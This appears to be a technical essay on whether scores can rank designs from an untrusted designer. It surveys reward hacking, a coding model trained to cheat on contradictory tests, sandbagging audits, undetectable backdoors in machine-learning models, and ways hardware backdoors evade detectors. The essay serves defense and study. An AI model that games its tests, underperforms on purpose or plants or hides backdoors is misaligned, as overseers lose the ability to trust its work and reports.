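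Skalse and colleagues then prove that if the robot may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy is of little use. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The argument is simplest if the robot can choose randomly between two complete policies at the start. When a pair of rewards is unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy has the same proxy value as a 60 percent chance of the best policy and a 40 percent chance of the worst, but the same true value as a 40 percent chance of the best and a 60 percent chance of the worst. An even chance of the best and the worst then has a lower proxy value than the third policy but a higher true value, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The percentage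 must therefore be the same under both rewards for every policy, so they rank all policies identically.

This theorem does not prove that every security score can be gamed, because it assumes that the robot has a continuous range of policies and that rewards add up over time in a finite environment. A reviewer usually accepts one program from a finite set, and a score such as the effort needed for the easiest attack is a minimum rather than a sum.

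Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. But their proof constructs the proxy by starting from the true reward and adjusting it until two policies score equally. To build a proxy this way, a reviewer would have to know the true exploitability of every design already, and so would not need the proxy.

Unhackability also guarantees only the relative order of designs. If one design scores better than another, it is no more exploitable, but both may be highly exploitable. Designs with equal scores can differ in exploitability, and the designer can choose the most exploitable of them.

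Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if ordinary training would never reach it. This objection is weaker when the designer is hostile and may look for such a pair.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some baseline behavior, as a car's average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the baseline does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a result that rules out this kind of hacking. The result is useful for training an AI, but it covers only the policy with the best proxy score. An untrusted designer needs only an acceptable score and can use the remaining freedom to gain leverage.

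### Overoptimization in trained models

Developers often train a language model to optimize a score from a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people prefer. In 2023 Gao and colleagues studied this process using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare the score with the preferences it was meant to predict. The gold reward rose at first and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point.

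Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. In their mathematical model, the improvement in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible answers.
- *K* measures how far optimization may move the model's choices from where they started.
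- *M* is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data.
- *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

When *K* is small, more optimization raises this limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only very slowly. If *p* is 1, the data limit is about 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the same square-root pattern explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

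A reviewer who trains a score on examples of safe and unsafe designs may see similarly slow gains. The comparison also understates the reviewer's difficulty, because the errors in these reward models are accidental and the optimizer has no goal of its own, whereas a hostile designer would look for the errors that help them most.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to fool.

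The effect of the optimizer's ability is less clear. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents often earn a higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones. But the paper also cites an experiment in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

Coding models also learn to optimize against tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, then evaluating it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a program that cheats can pass. Some versions of the model first received character training, which is meant to instill rules or values, but this did not prevent the cheating.

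The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several precautions against such cheating. The developers graded each submission in a separate environment, so that changes the model had made to its own environment did not carry over. They removed project history that might reveal the answer, because agents had exploited such history in the *SusVibes* tests described earlier. A second AI examined submissions that passed, and any it judged to be cheating earned no reward. These precautions are sensible, but the second AI's judgment is another score, and training still rewards any cheating it misses.

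Developers can use security scores as rewards too. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a model to write Python programs and gives a lower reward to code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns. This encourages the model to avoid those patterns, which is useful if they cause most of its security mistakes. But a clean Bandit report is then weaker evidence of security than before, because the model has learned to produce one, so the reviewer should use a different check.

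### FANCI and malicious circuits

Chip designers often buy parts of a design from outside companies, so hardware researchers have long worked on scores for untrusted designs. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes one called FANCI, which looks for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output. A backdoor that responds only to a rare secret input tends to contain such wires.

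FANCI's basic measure is the control value of an input, which is the share of rows in a circuit's truth table where changing that input would change the output. A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs, so a circuit with four inputs has a table with 16 rows. If the output is 1 only when all four inputs are 1, changing the first input changes the output only in the two rows where the other three are 1. The control value of the first input is therefore 2/16 = 0.125.

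If a circuit instead checks for a secret 64-bit key, each key bit has a control value of about 2⁻⁶³. Complete tables for such circuits would be far too large, so FANCI estimates the values from a random sample, usually of 32,768 rows. It then combines the values for each wire, for instance by averaging them, and flags wires with unusually low results for a person to inspect.

Waksman tested FANCI on 18 backdoored designs from TrustHub, a public collection. FANCI flagged at least one wire in every backdoor with each of the four ways of combining control values. It also raised false alarms on about 8 percent of each design in the group of smallest designs, and on less than 1 percent in the other groups. Some harmless circuits, such as one that responds only to division by zero, also have low control values.

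FANCI's detection of all 18 backdoors was a strong result, but it is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15 percent, even for new backdoors of the same kind. Eleven of the 18 were variations on a single small design. More importantly, the people who made these backdoors were not trying to get past FANCI. Some teams that did try, in a 2013 contest, succeeded.

*Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) reports that FANCI failed to detect malicious circuits that researchers redesigned after its publication. In 2011, researchers had published circuits that evaded an earlier tool, UCI, and FANCI later caught those circuits. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) describes a general pattern in the field, in which new malicious designs get around each countermeasure. A tool's perfect result on existing backdoors is therefore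 poor evidence that it will catch new ones.

### Secret scores and combinations of scores

One response is to keep the score secret, since a designer can't deliberately optimize against an unknown measure. Suppose the reviewer adds a secret check to the earlier example, and it rejects nine of the ten high-leverage designs. A designer who doesn't know which one passes has a 10 percent chance of success with a single submission. But if the designer can try again after every rejection, they will succeed within ten attempts. A secret check therefore works only if the reviewer limits resubmissions and says little about why a design failed.

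Secrets also leak, and a capable AI could guess many of the likely measures from published research. Waksman assumes that attackers know every detail of the defenses, because hardware takes so long to develop that they have time to find out. It is safer to publish the method and make random choices after the designer submits the design. FANCI does this when it samples rows, so a designer can't prepare for the rows it will examine.

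Another response is to use several scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes training several reward models together to estimate how uncertain their scores are. Aouad and colleagues list such combinations, along with deliberately pessimistic estimates, among the methods that reduce overoptimization. A reviewer can apply the same idea by requiring a design to pass a threshold on every score, because averaging the scores would let the designer offset a bad result on one with good results on the others.

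The benefit of using several scores depends on whether they miss different designs. Suppose there are 1,000 high-leverage designs and each of three scores misses 10 percent of them. Only about one design gets past all three scores if the misses are independent, but 100 do if the scores all miss the same designs. Many code measures overlap in what they miss. For example, length, complexity and attack surface would all stay the same if a designer changed one constant in a security check.

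Even when the scores are independent, a designer can succeed by finding a single design that passes all of them. Waksman therefore recommends combining three kinds of defense that work at different stages, so that a backdoor has to get past all three. FANCI examines the design before manufacture, added circuits scramble the inputs so that a secret trigger is less likely to reach a backdoor intact, and monitors check for harmful behavior while the chip runs.

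### Outside limits and proved bounds

A limit enforced outside the design does not require the reviewer to recognize a bad design. Besides limits on privilege, Waksman gives an example of a limit for backdoors that wait before acting. A test might last 10 million clock cycles, while the backdoor counts to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. On a chip that runs a billion cycles per second, the test covers a hundredth of a second and the backdoor acts after about 18 minutes.

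The owner can prevent this by cutting power to the untrusted circuit at intervals shorter than the test. Each cut erases the count, so the circuit never runs uninterrupted for longer than it did during testing. Trusted circuits store the data the chip needs to continue its work. Someone other than the designer adds these protections after the design is finished, so the designer cannot alter them.

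The limit works even if the designer knows about it, but it stops only backdoors that depend on the passage of time. It also relies on testers to check that the saved data does not secretly include the count. Circuits whose memory must survive a loss of power need a different solution.

A score with a proved bound can cover a wider range of attacks. Haider and colleagues present HaTCh, an algorithm that tests a chip design before manufacture. They prove that it has a negligible chance of missing any backdoor in a precisely defined class, which is much larger than the set of known examples. For practical backdoors, its running time is polynomial in the number of wires, provided that certain facts about how well the backdoor is hidden are known.

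The designer can still look for a backdoor outside the class. Waksman also proves that a well-hidden trigger must produce at least one low control value in FANCI, but the theorem covers only circuits of fixed depth with no memory, and nearly all useful chips have memory.

A reviewer can close this gap by accepting only designs for which the proof holds. This requires a reliable way to check that a design meets the proof's conditions, and it may exclude many good designs. If the conditions instead describe the backdoor, such as how rarely it acts, the reviewer cannot check them from an honest designer's description and must enforce them another way.

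## Backdoors that no efficient score can detect

FANCI works only if a backdoor leaves a trace that a program can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in machine-learning models leave no such trace, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The proof covers every test that runs in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has invented yet.

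### Computational indistinguishability

Suppose one machine prints 1,000 truly random bits. Another picks a random 128-bit key and uses a cipher to stretch it into 1,000 bits. The second machine can print at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible, so its output is far from random. Someone with unlimited time could try every key to see whether any produces a given string. But at a billion billion keys per second this would take about 11 trillion years, and for a good cipher nobody knows a much faster test.

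Two sources like these are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart. A test *T* examines one sample and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage on the sources *P* and *Q* is

|Pr[*T*(*P*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*Q*) = 1]|.

For example, a test that outputs 1 for 60 percent of the samples from one source and 50 percent from the other has an advantage of 0.1. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, where *n* is the problem size, such as the key length. The sources are indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on. The definition concerns what happens as *n* grows, so it does not determine how large a particular model must be before its backdoor is safe from detection.

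### The 2022 theorems

In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company has a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a small change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, and it could sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models that contain it from normally trained models.

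| Type of model | What the reviewer may see | What the designer controls | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the model's answers to inputs the reviewer tries | The finished model | Reversing some one-way function |
| Random Fourier feature network | All the weights and training data | Only the random numbers used in training | Lattice problems, even for quantum computers |
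| Random ReLU network | All the weights and training data | Only the random numbers used in training | The planted clique problem |

Both kinds of network have a single hidden layer, a stage of calculation between input and output, which uses random weights.

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) points out that nobody has proved that any exist, although secure cryptography would be impossible without them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and one hard problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutual acquaintances that someone has hidden in a large random network.

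The result for any classifier relies on digital signatures. A reviewer who can read the model might recognize the code that checks the signatures, but still could not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some triggering inputs would not help anyone make new ones.

The results for the two networks are more troubling, because the reviewer sees everything. The company can run the prescribed training program on the bank's own data, and prove that it did, yet still plant a backdoor through its choice of random numbers. Revealing those numbers afterward does not help the bank, because they look random to every efficient test. In the Fourier version, however, the key is the same change for every input, so anyone who obtains one application from both before and after the change can work out the key.

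### Why no efficient score can rank these models

Suppose an efficient score *S* runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.30 on honest models and 0.40 on backdoored ones. A reviewer could turn it into a test by calculating *S*(*d*) for a model *d* and then answering "backdoored" with probability *S*(*d*). The test would give this answer for 30 percent of honest models and 40 percent of backdoored ones, so its advantage would be 0.1. The test's advantage always equals the difference between the two averages:

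|E[*S*(backdoored)] − E[*S*(honest)]|

The theorem makes this advantage negligible, so the difference between the averages must be negligible too. If a score has no upper limit, the reviewer can test whether it exceeds a threshold, and the share of models above any given threshold must be almost the same for both kinds.

The theorem also implies that no efficient score can rank pairs of one honest and one backdoored model noticeably better than a coin flip. Suppose a score rated the backdoored model as worse in 70 percent of such pairs. A reviewer with a suspect model could train an honest one on the same data and compare their scores, flipping a coin if they tied. The suspect would come out worse half the time if it were honest and 70 percent of the time if it were backdoored. This test would have an advantage of 0.2, which the theorem rules out.

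This applies to complexity, control values, an AI reviewer's rating and any other number that a program can efficiently calculate from the model. Requiring good results on several scores doesn't help, because a program that calculates and combines them all is also efficient. Failed attacks are weak evidence in general, and here they cannot help the reviewer tell the two kinds of model apart, because an AI attacker's success rate is also such a score.

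If a backdoored model gives its designer high leverage, a bounding score must rate it as dangerous. Any efficient score has almost the same distribution on honest models as on backdoored ones, so an efficient bounding score must also rate nearly all honest models as dangerous. A reviewer who relied on it would have to reject almost the whole class.

The reviewer can still control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, require a proof that the designer drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Each option removes the freedom the designer needs to insert the backdoor. But these remedies work only if the training procedure is fixed in advance, so they are much harder to apply when the client is also paying for the designer's expertise. External limits on what the model's decisions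 can do don't depend on finding the backdoor.

### Deeper networks and language models

The lattice-based backdoor is less useful to its designer than it first appears. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the designer's. The theorem showed only that nobody could detect the backdoor, not that it gave the designer an advantage over outsiders.

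Bogdanov and colleagues prove both for a class of networks that can have many layers. The class has three restrictions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which compresses *n* numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers cannot turn a small change into a very large one, or a large change into a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

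With the key, the designer can change any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, even a reviewer with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*) in detecting the backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed into 100, that is about 1 percent.

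The honest and backdoored networks can be this similar because both contain such pairs. They differ only in whether anybody knows one. How difficult an attack would be for the designer therefore depends on knowledge that no score could recover from the model, even with unlimited computing time.

Most models in use fall outside these classes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proofs for networks require weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have. The paper extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends it to two types of modern image classifier. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that these backdoors are undetectable is partly experimental or depends on other assumptions.

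One method of backdooring language models uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The obfuscation is far too slow to be practical, and even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits. Another method plants a backdoor that no efficient search can trigger, but a reviewer who reads the weights may be able to detect it. Neither method gives a large language model a practical backdoor that provably escapes such a reviewer.

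### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A reviewer who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still catch someone using it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. An input drawn at random from that distribution becomes the trigger.
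3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the permitted functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If the dimension is 1,000, this condition means the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 1,000. Such a rare exception makes the function unusual for its class, so the defender can learn a more typical function from examples and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If an efficient program can learn the class, the defense is efficient too.

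Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defense. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, the inputs are random strings of bits, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The original tree uses 30 or more questions on at most 1,000/2³⁰ of inputs, which is slightly less than one in a million. If it uses fewer than 30 on the trigger, the backdoored tree must use more than 30, since otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The defender can therefore reject any input that requires 30 or more questions.

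The random trigger is the condition that most favors the defender. Christiano and colleagues write that inserting an undetectable backdoor becomes too easy if the attacker can choose the trigger. Their guarantees may apply to a designer who has to misjudge a case that somebody else supplies, but not to one who picks a secret password as the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A reviewer might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs.

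They start from an old technique for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by some large number, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, because 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1 percent, without revealing to the user which inputs the program gets wrong.

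A backdoor is harder to correct because the designer chooses where the errors are. The 2024 methods query the model on random inputs that are related to the real one but each look like ordinary data, so few of them are likely to trigger the backdoor. If the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the reviewer can correct the model's answers one input at a time. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the reviewer can produce an entire clean model.

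These guarantees depend on the pattern in the real data, which the designer does not control, and require no access to the model's code or weights. A simpler defense averages the model's answers over inputs close to the real one, but a designer can defeat it by corrupting all the nearby answers. The 2024 methods are limited because few real tasks are known to have such simple patterns. If a reviewer knows that a task has one, they could require cleaning for every model instead of trying to score which models need it.

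### The hardness assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

All these impossibility results would be in doubt if someone found efficient algorithms for the problems they assume to be hard. AI systems made several discoveries in this area in 2026.

On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption faster. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of two current standards based on such lattices.

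The 2022 theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so an algorithm for specially structured lattices does not refute it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) quotes a group of outside cryptographers who wrote that Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, although its confidence in structured ones fell.

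A quantum algorithm that Daniel Simon announced in the summer would have mattered more if it had worked, because it would have solved important lattice problems in polynomial time. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that three researchers soon proved that it could not work, and Bernstein (2026) notes that a computer has checked their proof.

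The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October concerns a different problem, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each with three terms. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial.

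The backdoor theorems require only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential. An attack taking 2 raised to the power √*n* steps is subexponential, but for *n* = 10,000 it would still take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while *n*² is only 100 million. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also does not necessarily speed up attacks on ciphers. An attacker would first have to express the cipher as a list of conditions, which could increase the number of unknowns from the 128 bits of a key to thousands. Solving for all of them could take longer than trying every key.

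The refutation weakens some older arguments that used variants of the hypothesis to conclude that finding nearly exact solutions to lattice problems takes exponential time. But the backdoor theorem relies on the difficulty of finding much rougher approximations, which those arguments did not cover.

On December 2, US security agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not name the systems but saw no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the findings affect one of these assumptions. If they do, some of the backdoors might become detectable, but the results published so far give reviewers no practical way to find them.

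### Ordinary software and hardware

The theorems about undetectable backdoors in neural networks do not apply directly to ordinary programs or chips. The proofs that hold even when a reviewer sees all the weights depend on models that contain many random numbers, among which the designer can hide a secret. Readable source code has far fewer places to hide one, and an unexplained random-looking constant stands out.

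The closest result is another theorem from Christiano and colleagues, about Boolean circuits. These are the networks of simple logical operations that make up digital chips, and they can also represent any program that runs for a limited time. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can win the trigger game for all circuits of polynomial size, even when the trigger is random. However, the proof scrambles the honest circuit as well as the backdoored one, so a reviewer who accepts only readable designs could reject both. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for shallow circuits, in which signals pass through only a few layers of operations.

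Nobody has shown whether an efficient score can find every backdoor in readable software of a useful size. For chips, even HaTCh's guarantee covers only one class of malicious circuits. Readable designs are relatively safe, but cryptographic code is a known exception because it needs random-looking constants. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC, a standard random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor. Like the other systems mentioned earlier, it publishes two curve points, *P* and *Q*, that look the same whether or not anyone knows the secret number linking them.

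## Ranking competing designs and testing the ranking

A reviewer who has measured several designs still has to choose one, and the measures often disagree. In this hypothetical example, three designs for the same task all passed verification.

| Design | Attack surface | Administrator rights | Cheapest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3 | $40,000 |
| B | 90 | 5 | $60,000 |
| C | 130 | 6 | $30,000 |

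One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, which has the largest attack surface, the most administrator rights and the cheapest attack. The reviewer can therefore drop C without deciding which measure matters most.

This conclusion depends on the figures being accurate. If the testers missed a $20,000 attack on both A and B, neither would dominate C. The costs should also be those of the most dangerous attacker, since switching from an outsider's costs to the designer's reversed the ranking in the invoice example.

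### Two weightings of the same figures

A is better on administrator rights, and B is better on the other two measures. To combine the measures into one total, the reviewer must first put points, rights and dollars on a common scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes several ways to do this. One is the min-max method, which rescales each measure using the range between its lowest and highest values. Here, the safest value among the three designs becomes 0 and the most dangerous becomes 1.

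| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Administrator rights | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cheapest attack | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Total with 60% on rights and 20% on each of the others | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1 |

B is safer with equal weights, but A is safer if rights count for 60 percent. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment, because here it means accepting one extra administrator right in exchange for raising the cost of the cheapest attack by $10,000. A reviewer who would refuse that trade should not use equal weights.

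The reviewer can also try every possible combination of the three weights. If all combinations count equally, B ranks higher in 76 percent of them and A in 24 percent. The 76 percent depends on the reviewer's choice of measures, two of which favor B, so it is not the probability that B is safer.

A weight also doesn't determine how much a measure influences the total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a dean who rates staff by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are unrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the average. Teaching and administration account for about 11 percent each.

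Making the variances equal does not solve the problem if some measures overlap. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has almost three times as much influence on the total as publications. Lines of code, total complexity and attack surface all tend to grow with a program's size, so a total that includes all three partly counts size three times.

The other candidates can affect the result too. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) gives examples in which adding alternatives reverses the order of existing ones. The min-max method has this problem because the extreme values set the scale. Suppose A's designer also submits D, a design with an attack surface of 1,000, six administrator rights and an attack cost of $1,000. Nobody would choose D, but it widens two of the scales, which reduces A's disadvantages in the scoring. With equal weights,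 A's total falls from 0.47 to 0.12 while B's stays at 0.22, so A now wins.

Even dropping C can change the winner from B to A, as happens when rights count for 51 percent of the score and the other measures share the rest equally. The reviewer can avoid both problems by fixing the scales before seeing the designs, for example by measuring each design's distance from the baseline.

### Leaving A and B unranked

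A partial order ranks one design above another only if the first dominates the second. In this example, A and B are both above C, and neither is above the other. The two mail servers compared earlier are also unranked relative to each other, since each was better on at least one measure. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of methods that use partial orders, points out that these methods need no weights and avoid the arbitrariness of a single index.

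A partial order is safer than a weighted total for a reviewer who doesn't trust the designer. In a total, a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another, even though an attacker needs only one weakness. A designer who knows the weights can also improve whichever measure raises the design's rank with the least effort. A partial order has no weights to exploit, and a decoy like D cannot change how A compares with B.

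Ranking by dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If two designs differ on *k* unrelated measures, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 25 percent for three measures and 0.2 percent for ten. A designer can also keep a poor design from being dominated by making it the best on one trivial measure. The reviewer should therefore choose a few important measures in advance.

To decide between A and B, the reviewer can weigh B's two extra administrator rights against its attack surface, which is 30 points smaller. The rights may matter more if they would let an attacker read every customer's data. The reviewer can also ask whether B needs those rights. A revised B with three rights would dominate A if the other figures stayed the same.

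### Criteria for a valid score

Before relying on any ranking, the reviewer should test it on designs whose exploitability is already known. Researchers have argued for decades about what makes a software measure valid. *Software Metrics Validation Criteria* (Meneely, Smith and Williams, 2010) reviews 20 publications and lists the 47 criteria found in them, some of which conflict. Six are particularly useful here.

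| Criterion | Meaning | How a reviewer can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A priori validity | The hypothesis comes before the correlation | Fix the measures and weights before the test |
| Rank consistency | The score and the quality give the same order | Compare the ranking with the known order |
| Discriminative power | A critical value separates good from bad | Check that the acceptance threshold does so |
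| Trackability | The score changes when the quality changes | Repair a weakness and score the design again |
| Repeatability | The result holds for several projects | Use different kinds of designs and designers |
| Non-exploitability | Developers cannot manipulate the score | Pay designers to beat it |

A priori validity matters because if a reviewer tries many scores, one will usually pass by chance. If a reviewer tests 20 useless, independent scores and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

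Non-exploitability, here a property of the score rather than the design, has received less attention. Meneely and colleagues trace it to a single 1978 publication. *Methodology For Validating Software Metrics* proposes six criteria, including consistency, tracking and repeatability. None of the six concerns manipulation, which is a reasonable omission if developers are honest.

### A blind test with planted weaknesses

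A basic test has four steps:

1. An organizer collects working designs and plants weaknesses of different severity in them.
2. The organizer ranks the designs by how much it costs to exploit each one, and keeps this order secret.
3. The reviewer's team scores the designs without knowing where the weaknesses are.
4. The organizer compares the two rankings.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of designs, the organizer checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

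tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five designs form ten pairs. If the rankings order eight pairs the same way and two differently, tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If they agree on only five pairs, tau is (5 − 5)/10 = 0, which is what a useless score would get on average.

Five designs are too few for a reliable test. Of their 120 possible orders, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6, so a random ranking would do this well about 12 percent of the time. With ten designs, it would do so only 0.8 percent of the time.

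Tau can also be high when the top-ranked design is a bad choice. Suppose a score ranks 20 designs correctly except that it puts the most exploitable one first. It gets 19 of the 190 pairs wrong, so tau is still 0.8, but a reviewer who takes the top design gets the worst one. The organizer should therefore also report where the top-ranked design stands in the true order.

The designs need to differ widely in exploitability. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) compared CVSS and EPSS scores with the results of real attacks. For each of 603 known vulnerabilities, AI agents tried to build a small application around the vulnerable software and then attack it. A separate AI model rated each result from 0 (no evidence of exploitation) to 3 (full compromise). Spearman's rank correlation with these ratings, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.062 for EPSS and 0.016 for CVSS, and neither was significantly different from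 zero.

These results are weaker evidence against the two scores than they appear, because there were few real differences in exploitability to predict. The agents had at least some success against 409 of the 424 applications they managed to build, and 295 of the 424 reached level 2. The other 179 vulnerabilities counted as level 0 because the agents failed to build a working application. Attacking the designs is still a good way to establish their true order, as long as some are much harder to exploit than others.

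The scorers should not know how many designs have a weakness. In most collections of chips with planted backdoors, every chip has one, and researchers know where it is. Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Seeker's Dilemma* that this lets researchers tune their detectors to the collection. Their own test set mixes clean and backdoored circuits, and they used software to rewrite each circuit in 18 ways that do not change its function.

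*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector called HW2VEC that had caught nearly 100 percent of the backdoors in the original circuits. The detector caught between 0 and 80 percent in the rewritten circuits, depending on the circuit and the kind of rewriting. After the researchers added 16 clean circuits to its training data, it caught between 0 and 20 percent, because it had become more likely to label a circuit clean.

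Detection rates alone can mislead, since a detector that flags everything catches every backdoor. With its original training data, HW2VEC also flagged an average of 80 percent of the clean versions of one circuit. Sarihi and colleagues propose a formula that combines both kinds of error:

(1 − *FP*) / (1/α + *FN*)

*FP* is the share of clean designs that the detector flags, *FN* is the share of backdoored designs that it misses, and α is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A detector with an *FP* and *FN* of 10 percent each scores higher than one with an *FP* of 40 percent and an *FN* of 2 percent if α is 1 (0.82 against 0.59), but lower if α is 10 (4.5 against 5.0). The reviewer should choose α before the test, like any other weight.

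Blind tests are hard to repeat because the scorers learn the answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team looked for AI models trained to underperform on purpose. With only ten models and one team, the researchers could not estimate how often the team's methods would work. They also warn that a method's success after the answers are known is weak evidence that it would have worked blind.

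One solution is to replace the human team with AI agents, which can start each test with no memory of the last. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to a varied set of models with planted behaviors, so researchers can compare auditing tools under the same conditions. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that AI auditors had severe limitations and that people were better at detection.

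### Paying designers to beat the score

Even a well-run blind test uses designs that nobody has tuned to the score. The organizer should therefore repeat the test with designers who know how designs are scored and who win a prize if their design ranks highly despite a weakness they can exploit. These designers should get as many attempts and as much feedback as the real designer will.

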